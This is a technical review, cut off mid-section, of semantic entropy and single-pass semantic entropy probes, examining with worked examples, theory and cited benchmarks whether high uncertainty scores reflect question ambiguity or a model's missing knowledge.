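# Separating question ambiguity from model ignorance in single-pass uncertainty probes

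## How semantic entropy and its probes work, and why a high score has two causes

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to the same question differ in meaning across repeated runs. The answers can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. Researchers at the University of Oxford proposed the measure in 2023 to catch made-up answers. They reasoned that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned and to produce something different each time when it has not learned the fact. The measure takes a lot of computation because scoring one question typically requires five to ten answers. In 2024 members of the same group built a substitute that needs less computation, called the semantic entropy probe. It is a small linear classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether semantic entropy would be high.

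Both tools treat disagreement among answers as a sign of ignorance. Answers can also disagree for other reasons, as three short questions show.

A question is underspecified when it lacks information needed to determine what the user is asking. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the series The Office end?", which could refer to the American series or the British one. A multi-answer question is clear but has more than one correct answer. An example from *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) is "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", since Elsa and Anna are both correct. A knowledge gap occurs when the model lacks the information needed to answer a clear question. "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" has exactly one correct answer, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that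 the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates in three attempts ("03-07", "15-06" and "01-01"), although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

Question ambiguity is a convenient term for both the *Office* and *Frozen* cases, but only the *Office* question can be narrowed to a single answer by a clarification ("the American version"). The *Frozen* question is already fully specified and still has two correct answers. The distinction is not always sharp. Tomov and colleagues also offer "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" as a multi-answer question, with metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors among the correct replies, though a doctor who knew the patient's history could presumably shorten that list. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates underspecified from correctly specified queries, then divides each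 kind by whether its set of answers is finite. "Which continent is the most diverse?" is underspecified and has a handful of possible answers that depend on what "diverse" means, while "Write a poem about AI" is correctly specified and has unlimited good answers.

The cause matters because each one calls for a different response. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) recommends asking the user when the input is ambiguous, and abstaining or looking the answer up when the model lacks knowledge. When several answers are correct, the model can give any of them with confidence.

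Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the spread of valid answers and remains even for a perfectly informed model, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and would disappear with more knowledge. The *Frozen* question produces the aleatoric kind and the birthday question the epistemic kind. The *Office* question is harder to classify. A model that knew every fact about television would still not know which series the user meant, so the uncertainty is aleatoric as long as the wording stays the same, and Nahum and colleagues classify it that way. But the user can remove it by clarifying the question, and aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible. Partly for that reason, Goloburda and colleagues treat ambiguous inputs, multiple valid outputs and missing knowledge as three separate sources of uncertainty.

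### Calculating semantic entropy

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when every outcome is equally likely. Computing it directly over a language model's sentences gives misleading results, because the same fact can be phrased in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over those three strings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Counting the two phrasings of Paris as one answer with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33.

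The semantic entropy calculation has three steps. Most later work follows the version that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

The researcher first samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, changing only the random seed. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks its most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. Semantic entropy uses temperature 1 because the aim is to capture the full spread of the model's answers.

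The second step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "He was born in Leeds" and "He was born in England" are different answers, because the first entails the second but the second does not entail the first. The comparison must also include the question, since the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself. Either a small model built for entailment or a general chatbot with a suitable prompt compares the answers. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group when none matches. When Kuhn and colleagues checked the small entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

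The third step is to compute the entropy of the groups. If the groups have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_K, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A group's probability can be calculated by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled wordings in that group. The simpler "discrete" version instead uses the group's share of all the samples. Farquhar and colleagues found that this worked about as well, and it also works on commercial models that return only text.

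### One score, two causes

Suppose a model answers "Name one princess in Frozen" with Elsa in seven of ten samples and Anna in the other three. Suppose the same model also guesses the birthplace of an obscure person it has learned almost nothing about, and says Leeds seven times and Bradford three times.

| *Frozen* question | Birthplace question | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
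| Elsa | Leeds | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Anna | Bradford | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | 10 | 1.0 | **0.61 nats** |

The two scores are identical because the formula uses only the shares. Both princesses are correct, and the obscure person may have been born in neither town, but neither fact affects the score. An underspecified question can produce the same score if seven samples give 2013, when the American *Office* ended, and three give 2003, when the British one ended. A mixture of causes can also produce it. If a model answered Elsa seven times and Cinderella three times, the score would still be 0.61, but part of the spread would be due to error.

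A score of 0.61 is normal in the *Frozen* case, even for a perfectly informed model. Tomov and colleagues estimated from how often the facts occur together in text that such a model would say Elsa with probability 0.67 and Anna with probability 0.33. That distribution has an entropy of 0.63 nats, and ten samples from it are most likely to split 7 to 3, which gives a score of 0.61. A model could score zero only by never mentioning Anna, which would make it a worse match to the truth.

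A perfectly informed model can even score higher than one that is guessing. Another of their questions asks for one essential component of the fire triangle. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct and about equally common answers, so a perfectly informed model would score 1.1 nats, well above the model guessing between Leeds and Bradford. More generally, a model that draws evenly among N equally good answers has a semantic entropy of ln N, which rises with the number of right answers. Real models do spread their probability this way. *MAQA* (2024), which tests uncertainty measures on multi-answer questions, shows a model dividing its probability among Italy, Spain and Greece when all three are correct.

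Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does "not distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty". They aimed to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have changed them. Semantic entropy measures the arbitrariness. Inferring from this that an answer is wrong is safe when a question has one correct answer, since a model that gives four different answers must be wrong in at least three of them. The inference is much less safe for the *Frozen* question. Even so, the paper's discussion attributes the errors the method detects to "a lack of LLM knowledge", and readers can easily apply that explanation to questions where it does not hold.

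Some papers call semantic entropy purely aleatoric, which is confusing because they define the term differently. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) takes a Bayesian view, in which many different models are compatible with the training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which of these models is right, and aleatoric uncertainty is the spread within a given model. By that definition, the semantic entropy of one model is always aleatoric, even when the model is guessing at a birthplace. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the label in a similar way and criticizes semantic entropy for missing a lack of knowledge altogether. Under the definitions given earlier, which compare the model with a perfectly informed one, the guessed birthplace is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty, and semantic entropy does respond to it. The criticism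 is partly right, though, because a model that gives the same wrong answer five times out of five has a semantic entropy of zero. A low score therefore does not prove that the model knows the answer.

Measurement error adds to the difficulty. Grouping sometimes separates answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the judge put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so a consistent set of answers came out as uncertain. Small samples also distort the score. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the discrete score from ten samples with a reference value computed from a hundred, and found that the ten-sample score is too low on average because it misses rarer answers. That score cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however many answers there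 are. One question in the study's data has 722 acceptable kinds of answer, and a model that drew evenly on all of them would have a true semantic entropy of 6.6 nats. A question with hundreds of right answers can therefore get the same maximum score as one that draws ten unrelated guesses.

### How a probe learns to predict the score

The next development aimed to reduce the computation that semantic entropy requires. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group behind the method, estimates that it takes about ten times as much computation as simply answering the question, including the comparisons between answers. That is acceptable for a medical query but hard to justify for every message to a chatbot.

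In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) set out to get the score from a single run. Each layer of a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each token it processes. Llama-2-7B, one of the models they used, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a property from hidden states, in this case whether semantic entropy is high.

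To build the training set, the researchers first have the model answer each question by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step, and store a hidden state from that run. They then draw ten more answers to the same question at temperature 1, group them, and compute the discrete semantic entropy. The hidden state is the probe's input, and the entropy supplies its label. This method doesn't need the correct answers, whereas accuracy probes are trained on labels that record whether the model was right. The paper's printed formula for the entropy mistakenly divides the size of each group by the number of groups, which would give the 7 to 3 split "probabilities" of 3.5 and 1.5. The right denominator is the number of samples, as in Farquhar et al. and McCabe et al.

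Kossen and colleagues turn the continuous entropy score into a yes-or-no label by choosing a threshold. Each candidate threshold divides the training questions into a low group and a high group. They add up the squared distances between each question's entropy and its group's average, then choose the threshold with the smallest total. For five questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.61, 1.61 and 2.30, a threshold between 0.61 and 1.61 gives the smallest total, about 0.43, compared with about 1.50 one place lower and 1.45 one place higher. A 7 to 3 split of answers, which has an entropy of 0.61, therefore counts as low in this example, but it could count as high among questions with less varied answers. Either way, the *Frozen* question and the birthplace question get the same label.

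The last step is logistic regression. The probe multiplies every number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that semantic entropy is high. For their summary results, the researchers joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, which makes 20,480 numbers for Llama-2-7B. They used 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length ones, drawn from four collections of trivia, encyclopaedia, biomedical and web-search questions. Generating the answers requires graphics processors, but an ordinary CPU can then fit the probe.

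They tried reading the hidden state at two positions. The first is the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The model has processed only the question by then, so the probe can make a prediction after a single pass, and a system could decline to answer before generating any text. The second is the last token of the greedy answer, just before the marker that ends the text. This requires generating one complete answer, but the hidden state can then reflect the answer as well as the question. Predictions were slightly better from this second position. Neither position requires the ten extra answers or the grouping, only one weighted sum, which takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

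The probe is trained only to predict semantic entropy, so if the *Frozen* question and the birthplace question have the same label, training does not reward the probe for separating them. A probe may even predict the label from the kind of question alone. Results for Llama-2-7B on the biomedical questions were unusually good even in early layers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe was largely picking out yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for varied answers whatever the model knows.

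But the probe's input contains much more information than its label. The label depends only on how ten sampled answers divide among a few meanings, whereas the hidden state holds thousands of numbers computed from the question itself. Those numbers may well differ between a question about a film with two princesses and one about a person who barely appears in the model's training data. Experiments can measure whether a probe trained on semantic entropy confuses question ambiguity with knowledge gaps. Even if it does, the confusion may be avoidable, because the same hidden state might contain enough information to tell them apart.

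## What theory says a probe can and cannot separate

Whether a spread of answers reflects ambiguity or ignorance depends on how the answers compare with the truth. Tomov and colleagues compare two probability distributions over distinct answers: the predicted distribution p, which the model assigns, and the true distribution p*, which a perfectly informed model would assign. Semantic entropy is the entropy of p, so it does not take p* into account.

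Their measure of total uncertainty is the cross-entropy of p* and p, which is the average value of −ln p(y) when the answers y come from p*. It is large when the model gives little probability to answers that are in fact right. A line of algebra splits it into two parts:

−Σ p*(y) ln p(y) = −Σ p*(y) ln p*(y) + Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)]

Each sum runs over all the distinct answers. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. It is the entropy of the true distribution, H(p*), and does not depend on the model. The second term is the epistemic part. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p*‖p), which measures the mismatch between the true distribution and the model's, and is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

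Ten samples that split 7 to 3 give p = (0.7, 0.3) and a semantic entropy of 0.61 nats, whatever the truth is. The epistemic part varies a great deal:

| Question | p* | Semantic entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frozen*: Elsa and Anna both correct | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| Birthplace: Leeds correct | (1, 0) | 0.61 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Birthplace: Bradford correct | (0, 1) | 0.61 | 0 | 1.20 |

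If the person was born in neither town, the formula gives infinity, because the model never produced the right answer. Tomov and colleagues avoid this by assigning a probability of 0.01 to any correct answer missing from the samples, which makes the epistemic part 4.6 nats. The same rule applies to the model that answers Elsa seven times and Cinderella three times. Its aleatoric part is still 0.63, but its epistemic part is 1.12 because it never answers Anna.

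Semantic entropy is not the sum of the two parts either. In the Bradford case the sum is 1.20, about twice the semantic entropy. The sum equals the semantic entropy on average if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Suppose the model splits 7 to 3 between two answers on each of ten birthplace questions, and the leading answer is right on seven of them. The average epistemic part is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or 0.61 nats, which equals the semantic entropy. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) proves the general result for next-token predictions, that a calibrated model's average entropy equals its aleatoric plus its epistemic uncertainty.

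For a calibrated model, semantic entropy is a fair measure of total uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much of it comes from ambiguity in the question and how much from the model's ignorance. Calibration is also a weak requirement, since a model that ignored the context and always predicted each word at its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Pretrained models come close to calibration on ordinary text. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public checkpoints, the models' loss fell by less than 0.34%. That result is for single tokens, though, and may not hold for whole answers from a chatbot.

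### When there is one right answer

If a question has exactly one correct answer, p* puts all its probability on that answer, so H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part reduces to −ln p(correct answer). For this case, Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems that help explain why semantic entropy has done well on trivia benchmarks.

The first theorem is that high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If a model spreads its probability widely, no single answer can have much of it, including the correct one. A given entropy limits the probability of any one answer to some maximum α, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln α. With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.61 nats, α is 0.70 and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.36 nats. The guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With ten, the same entropy allows one answer a probability of 0.885, and the minimum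 drops to 0.12 nats.

Low entropy gives no such guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. The second theorem is that this cannot happen often if the model does well on average. Take all the questions on which entropy is at most 0.61. The leading answer then has a probability of at least 0.70. If it is correct, the epistemic part is at most 0.36. If it is wrong, the correct answer has at most 0.30, and the epistemic part is at least 1.20. Confident errors therefore add so much to the average loss that a model with a low average can make only a few of them. In symbols, if L is the average loss over all questions and γ is the smallest probability the leading answer can have, the chance that a low-entropy question has low epistemic uncertainty is at least

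1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × Pr(low entropy)]

With γ = 0.70, an average loss of 0.2 and low entropy on 80% of questions, the chance is at least 79%. If the average loss is 1 instead, the bound is below zero, which is too low to be informative.

That second case is a real possibility. According to *Semantic Energy*, in some datasets a model is wrong on nearly half of the questions where it gives the same answer every time. The theorem is sound, but it applies only if the average loss is low on the questions at hand.

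### When there may be several right answers

Neither theorem holds once p* can spread over several answers. Tomov and colleagues also prove, in a few lines, that no measure computed from p alone can outperform semantic entropy.

Any predicted distribution p over K answers is consistent with both zero epistemic uncertainty and a large amount of it. If the true distribution p* equals p, the epistemic part is zero. If the only correct answer is the one to which the model gives its smallest probability, the epistemic part is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is at least ln K because the smallest of K probabilities cannot exceed 1/K. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no score computed from it can distinguish them.

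For p = (0.7, 0.3), the two cases give 0 and 1.20 nats. The result applies to semantic entropy, the probability of the most likely answer, the number of distinct answers and every other formula whose only input is p. Drawing more samples does not help, since that only makes the estimate of p more accurate. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) repeats an old illustration of the same problem. A weather forecaster's stated chance of rain does not show how much the forecaster knows, since they may be very sure that it is 50% or may put it at 20% with little data.

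A method can escape the result only by using something other than p, such as the model's reaction to a changed prompt, or the link between two answers in a model trained to predict them in pairs. Comparing several models is not enough, though researchers usually treat disagreement within such an ensemble as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Suppose three models answer the fire-triangle question, and one always answers heat, one always fuel and one always oxygen. Their disagreement is as large as it can be, 1.10 nats, yet their average gives each correct answer a probability of one third, which matches the truth. Tomov and colleagues prove that this can happen at any level of disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out the opposite error, that mistakes shared by all the models produce no disagreement.

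Ambiguity is less of a problem when its extent is known. Tomov and colleagues consider a question whose K answers are all equally likely to be right, so that H(p*) has its maximum value of ln K. The epistemic part can then be calculated from p, and low entropy becomes a sign of ignorance instead of knowledge. On the fire-triangle question, a model that gives each answer one third has a semantic entropy of 1.10 and an epistemic part of zero. A model that gives heat 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a lower semantic entropy, 0.64, and a higher epistemic part, 0.51. A score of 0.64 is therefore too high for a question with one answer and too low for one with three equally likely answers. A detector lacks an estimate of how many answers there should be, which a separate signal for ambiguity could supply.

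### What a probe's label contains, and what its input contains

Tomov and colleagues say that their theory covers output-based and ensemble methods, and that they have only experiments for hidden states. The consequences for probes given here are therefore inferences from Tomov and colleagues' definitions and from how Kossen and colleagues train a semantic entropy probe.

Apart from sampling noise, the label the probe is trained on is a function of p, so the impossibility proof applies in full to a probe that predicts the label perfectly. Such a probe must confuse question ambiguity with model ignorance. More training data, a better choice of layer or a more flexible classifier would only make the probe reproduce this confusion more faithfully, because the confusion is already in the label.

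The same proof works with a hidden state in place of p. The true answer can differ while the hidden state stays the same, so no internal signal can determine the epistemic part exactly. For example, a model that has never learned where someone was born computes the same hidden state whether the answer is Leeds or Bradford, yet the epistemic part is 0.36 in one case and 1.20 in the other.

Separating the two causes requires much less than that. It is enough for a probe to predict a value near zero for questions like the *Frozen* one and a value near 0.61, the calibrated average, for questions like the birthplace one. The truth does not vary freely here, because each question has its own p*. Two questions can easily have the same p but different p*, in which case any score computed from p is the same for both. Some probe could still separate them unless their hidden states were also the same,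 which is very unlikely for the *Frozen* and birthplace questions.

Some function of the hidden state almost certainly separates question ambiguity from model ignorance, but that alone shows little, since a lookup table that memorised every question would be such a function. To be useful, a linear probe needs a rule that it can learn from a few thousand examples and that also works on new questions. Theory does not establish whether such a rule exists.

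*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally why it matters where uncertainty is measured. It divides a model's computation into four successive stages: the updates from each component, the resulting hidden states, the next-token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings. Each stage is computed from the one before, so information can be lost but not added. Semantic entropy is measured at the last stage, while a probe takes its input from the second. In an example with a small Qwen model, the sampled answers to a maths question all agree on a wrong result, while the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

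A model loses some information when it converts logits, the raw scores it computes for every token in its vocabulary, into probabilities. It exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which keeps the differences between them but discards their overall size. Two candidates with logits of 5.85 and 5 get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and so do two with logits of 1.85 and 1. *Semantic Energy* uses the logits themselves, on the theory that large values indicate thorough training on the subject. The paper tested two models on questions where all the sampled answers agreed, so semantic entropy was always zero and could not rank the answers. The logit score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing.

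This modestly supports the idea that the model's internal computation contains information that its sampled answers don't show. The experiment compared the logit score only with semantic entropy, so ordinary token probabilities might account for part of the gain. It also tested how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and included no ambiguous questions. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes, from a wider set of probing studies, that internal states can encode information about reliability that the outputs do not express.

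Even if the hidden state contains the needed information, a probe will learn to use it only if the training label depends on it. The label could be whether people judge the question ambiguous, or it could be the epistemic part itself, KL(p*‖p), which requires an estimate of p*. Tomov and colleagues trained probes to predict the epistemic part and got weak results on questions with several answers. Such results are hard to interpret because the hidden state may lack the information, the probe may be too simple, the training set may be too small, or the estimate of p* may be too noisy.

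### Why an imperfect probe could go either way

Real semantic entropy probes are far from perfect, and their errors may differ from those of semantic entropy itself. Suppose that every training question has one correct answer. High entropy then nearly always accompanies missing knowledge, so at least two kinds of feature in the hidden state would predict the label: signs of unfamiliarity, such as a name that was rare in the model's training data, and signs that several answers compete, whatever the reason. A probe that relied on competition between answers would give the *Frozen* question a high score, while one that relied on unfamiliarity would give it a low score. The second probe would avoid mistaking ambiguity for ignorance, but only because it failed to predict semantic entropy.

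A probe that detects unfamiliar subjects and one that detects a model's uncertainty over meanings would both do well on single-answer questions, so accuracy on those questions cannot distinguish them. Kossen and colleagues conclude from their experiments that hidden states capture uncertainty over meanings, but a probe that detected unfamiliar subjects could have produced much the same results. Distinguishing the two would require ambiguous questions about familiar subjects or clear questions about obscure ones.

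Some of the trivia questions used for training may also be ambiguous. The web-search questions that Kossen and colleagues used come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous. One question of this type is "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. Many such questions have one dominant reading and would not raise semantic entropy much, but training on those that do teaches the probe to give ambiguous questions high scores. A probe trained on the web queries might therefore confuse ambiguity with ignorance more than one trained on quiz questions.

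### Whether language has a true answer distribution

The whole analysis relies on p*, which is unknown for most questions. For the *Frozen* question, Tomov and colleagues estimated p* from 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna in English Wikipedia. They argue that a model trained on unlimited data would converge to the frequencies in that data, but concede that nobody has shown this for language models. For some questions, it is also doubtful that a well-informed model should reproduce those frequencies. Wikipedia's mentions of metformin in connection with diabetes, for example, are a poor guide to how often a doctor should recommend it.

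A different choice of p* changes the numbers, but not always the conclusion. If a perfectly informed model would name the two princesses equally often, the epistemic part for the 7 to 3 split rises from 0.002 to 0.09 nats, which is still far below the 1.20 nats of the Bradford case.

A more serious problem arises when a model always gives the same one of several correct answers. If it says Elsa every time, the epistemic part of its uncertainty is about 0.89 nats, because it leaves out Anna. That is more than twice the 0.36 nats for a model that gives the right birthplace only 70% of the time. Yet the first model is never wrong, and the user asked for only one princess. The split measures how well a model reproduces a distribution, not how likely its next answer is to be false. These two quantities agree fairly well when a question has one right answer but can differ when it has several.

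Underspecified questions raise a further problem because p* depends on what users mean. For "When did the series The Office end?", it depends on how many users have the American series in mind. Nahum and colleagues make the same point with "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", where the American reading is more likely than the Canadian or Australian one but does not rule them out. They also show that answers can hide ambiguity. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, so even a perfectly informed model would show no spread in its answers. Ignorance can also hide ambiguity. A model that knows only the American end date might answer 2013 under both readings of the *Office* question. Its semantic entropy would then be zero, although the question is ambiguous and the model lacks half of the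 facts.

### Disputes over the two terms

Researchers also disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. *Semantic Energy* and *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) both call the entropy of a model's output aleatoric. The label fits a widely used formula that adds the average entropy of several plausible models (aleatoric) to the disagreement among them (epistemic).

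This reading is wrong because the average entropy of the models only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the estimate can be very bad, as Bickford Smith and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). In the birthplace example, there is only one model and so no disagreement, and the formula assigns all 0.61 nats to the aleatoric part. The true aleatoric part is zero, because the person was born in one particular place. Calling semantic entropy aleatoric is therefore defensible as a definition, but it gives no reason to think that the spread comes from the question.

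Their wider complaint is that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many different concepts. In the literature they review, "aleatoric" can refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the average entropy just mentioned, or the entropy left after infinite training. They propose to start from a decision and the loss attached to its outcomes, and to define uncertainty as the loss a model expects from the action it considers best. Different choices of loss then give entropy or variance. They distinguish this uncertainty from measures that compare the model with an outside reference. In their terms, H(p*) is the dispersion of the reference data and KL(p*‖p) is a measure of predictive performance, so only the entropy of p describes the model's own uncertainty. This makes the impossibility result less surprising, since we wouldn't expect to measure a model's predictive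 performance without the right answers.

Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more training data does not necessarily remove epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses a hidden bit that determines the labels for one type of input and has no influence on another. Training on any number of examples of the second type does not reduce uncertainty about the first, but a single example of the first type eliminates it. Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty comes in two forms, one that more of the same data would remove and one that requires a different source. Many knowledge gaps in language models plausibly have the second form. If no public text mentions a person's birthday, training on more public text will not help, but training on the birth certificate would.

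Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that the two-way split suits conversational systems. They list seven schools of thought on what the terms mean and show that some contradict each other even in simple cases. For example, if the evidence leaves two possible models that make opposite predictions, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined by the models' disagreement but close to its minimum when defined by the number of models remaining. They also cite an experiment with image classifiers in which estimates of the two parts had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the estimates measured nearly the same thing.

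In a conversation, the uncertainty about the *Office* question is reducible while the chatbot can still ask which series the user means, and becomes irreducible once the chatbot decides not to ask. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on earlier work in engineering to argue that whether uncertainty is labelled reducible depends on what the modeller intends to reduce, not on the question itself.

This is a good reason not to train a probe on a label called simply "aleatoric", but a weaker objection to separating the causes of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves want systems to distinguish underspecified requests from missing knowledge, and they accept that the old terms remain useful when authors define them and state their purpose. Researchers can build question sets that vary missing details, multiple correct answers and missing knowledge separately, without deciding which of these to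 call aleatoric.

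## Controlled question sets: when ambiguity raises semantic entropy and when it does not

A probe trained on semantic entropy will mistake ambiguity for ignorance only if ambiguous questions have high semantic entropy. In the *Frozen* and *Office* examples, ambiguity raises entropy only if the model spreads its answers over everything that could be right. In experiments, models often do this when a question has several correct answers, but much less reliably when a question lacks a detail.

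### One question in three versions

Goloburda and colleagues ran the most direct test, using 539 triplets of related questions. Each triplet started from one of 592 web-search questions in *MAQA* that have a list of correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote the question in three ways, and graduate students checked and edited the results.

For the single-answer version, the researchers picked one answer from the list at random, and GPT-5 added clues until only that answer fitted. The multi-answer version asks for any one item on the list, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. GPT-5 made the underspecified version by removing a key detail from the single-answer question. In an example from its instructions, a question about a language of the Jammu region becomes "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?"

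Five models answered the questions: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. None is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 graded the replies. It counted a reply to an underspecified question as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer.

Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 uncertainty measures by their prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). If a system withholds its most uncertain answers first, the average quality of the remaining answers should rise as it withholds more. PRR divides that gain by the gain from a perfect ordering, so 0 is no better than withholding answers at random and 1 is perfect. The researchers stopped the calculation once 75% of the answers had been withheld, because a system that rejects nearly everything is useless.

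The table gives PRR averaged over the five models. Each family's row is the mean of its methods.

| Measure | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Single-answer and underspecified | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (5 methods) | 0.575 | 0.398 | 0.427 | 0.396 |
| Agreement among samples (5) | 0.529 | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.347 |
| Hybrids of the two (5) | 0.603 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.399 |
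| Confidence stated by the model (1) | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| **Semantic entropy** (one of the hybrids) | **0.589** | **0.429** | **0.444** | **0.425** |

All 16 methods did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Semantic entropy declined less than most, and with all three kinds of question combined, it scored within 0.001 of the best method.

Semantic entropy counts as a hybrid here because this version uses token probabilities. The triplet study did not include the discrete version, which Kossen and colleagues used to train their probes, but it did include the number of distinct meanings among the samples, which also ignores token probabilities. That measure's score fell from 0.448 to 0.302 on multi-answer questions and to 0.336 when underspecified questions were mixed in, so discrete semantic entropy probably degrades in much the same way.

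### Several correct answers

On multi-answer questions, the measures fail because correct answers get high uncertainty scores. Goloburda and colleagues found that Gemma's correct answers had higher uncertainty scores on multi-answer questions than on single-answer ones, and that these scores overlapped more with the scores of its wrong answers. A system that withholds answers with high uncertainty scores will therefore discard many correct ones.

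The average hides large differences between models, though.

| Model | Accuracy, single-answer | Accuracy, multi-answer | PRR of semantic entropy, single-answer | Same, multi-answer | Same, single-answer and underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.434 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.392 |
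| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 |

Llama-70B and GPT-4.1 account for nearly nine-tenths of the fall on multi-answer questions. For the small Llama model, semantic entropy worked slightly better on multi-answer questions, and for Qwen the type of question made almost no difference.

Goloburda and colleagues don't explain this pattern. One plausible reason is that a strong model usually knows several of the right answers, so its samples disagree mostly because it is choosing among them, while a weak model's samples still often disagree because it is guessing. If so, the confusion will get worse as models improve. The pattern could also be partly due to chance, because GPT-4.1 gave only 28 wrong answers to the single-answer questions and 44 to the multi-answer ones, and with so few errors a few odd scores can shift the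 PRR noticeably.

The triplets do not hold the model's knowledge constant either. A randomly chosen answer may be obscure, whereas a model asked for any one item can give the most familiar one. The three smaller models were six to eight points more accurate on the multi-answer version, which suggests that it was easier for them. Part of the change in PRR could therefore come from question difficulty rather than the number of correct answers.

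A question can also have many good answers and still produce low semantic entropy. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) sampled 50 completions for each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food", from both a chat model and its base model. On all eight prompts, the chat model gave fewer distinct answers than the base model and repeated its most common answer more often. Semantic entropy rises with the number of answers the model actually alternates between, which can be far smaller than the number of correct answers.

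### Asking for the whole list

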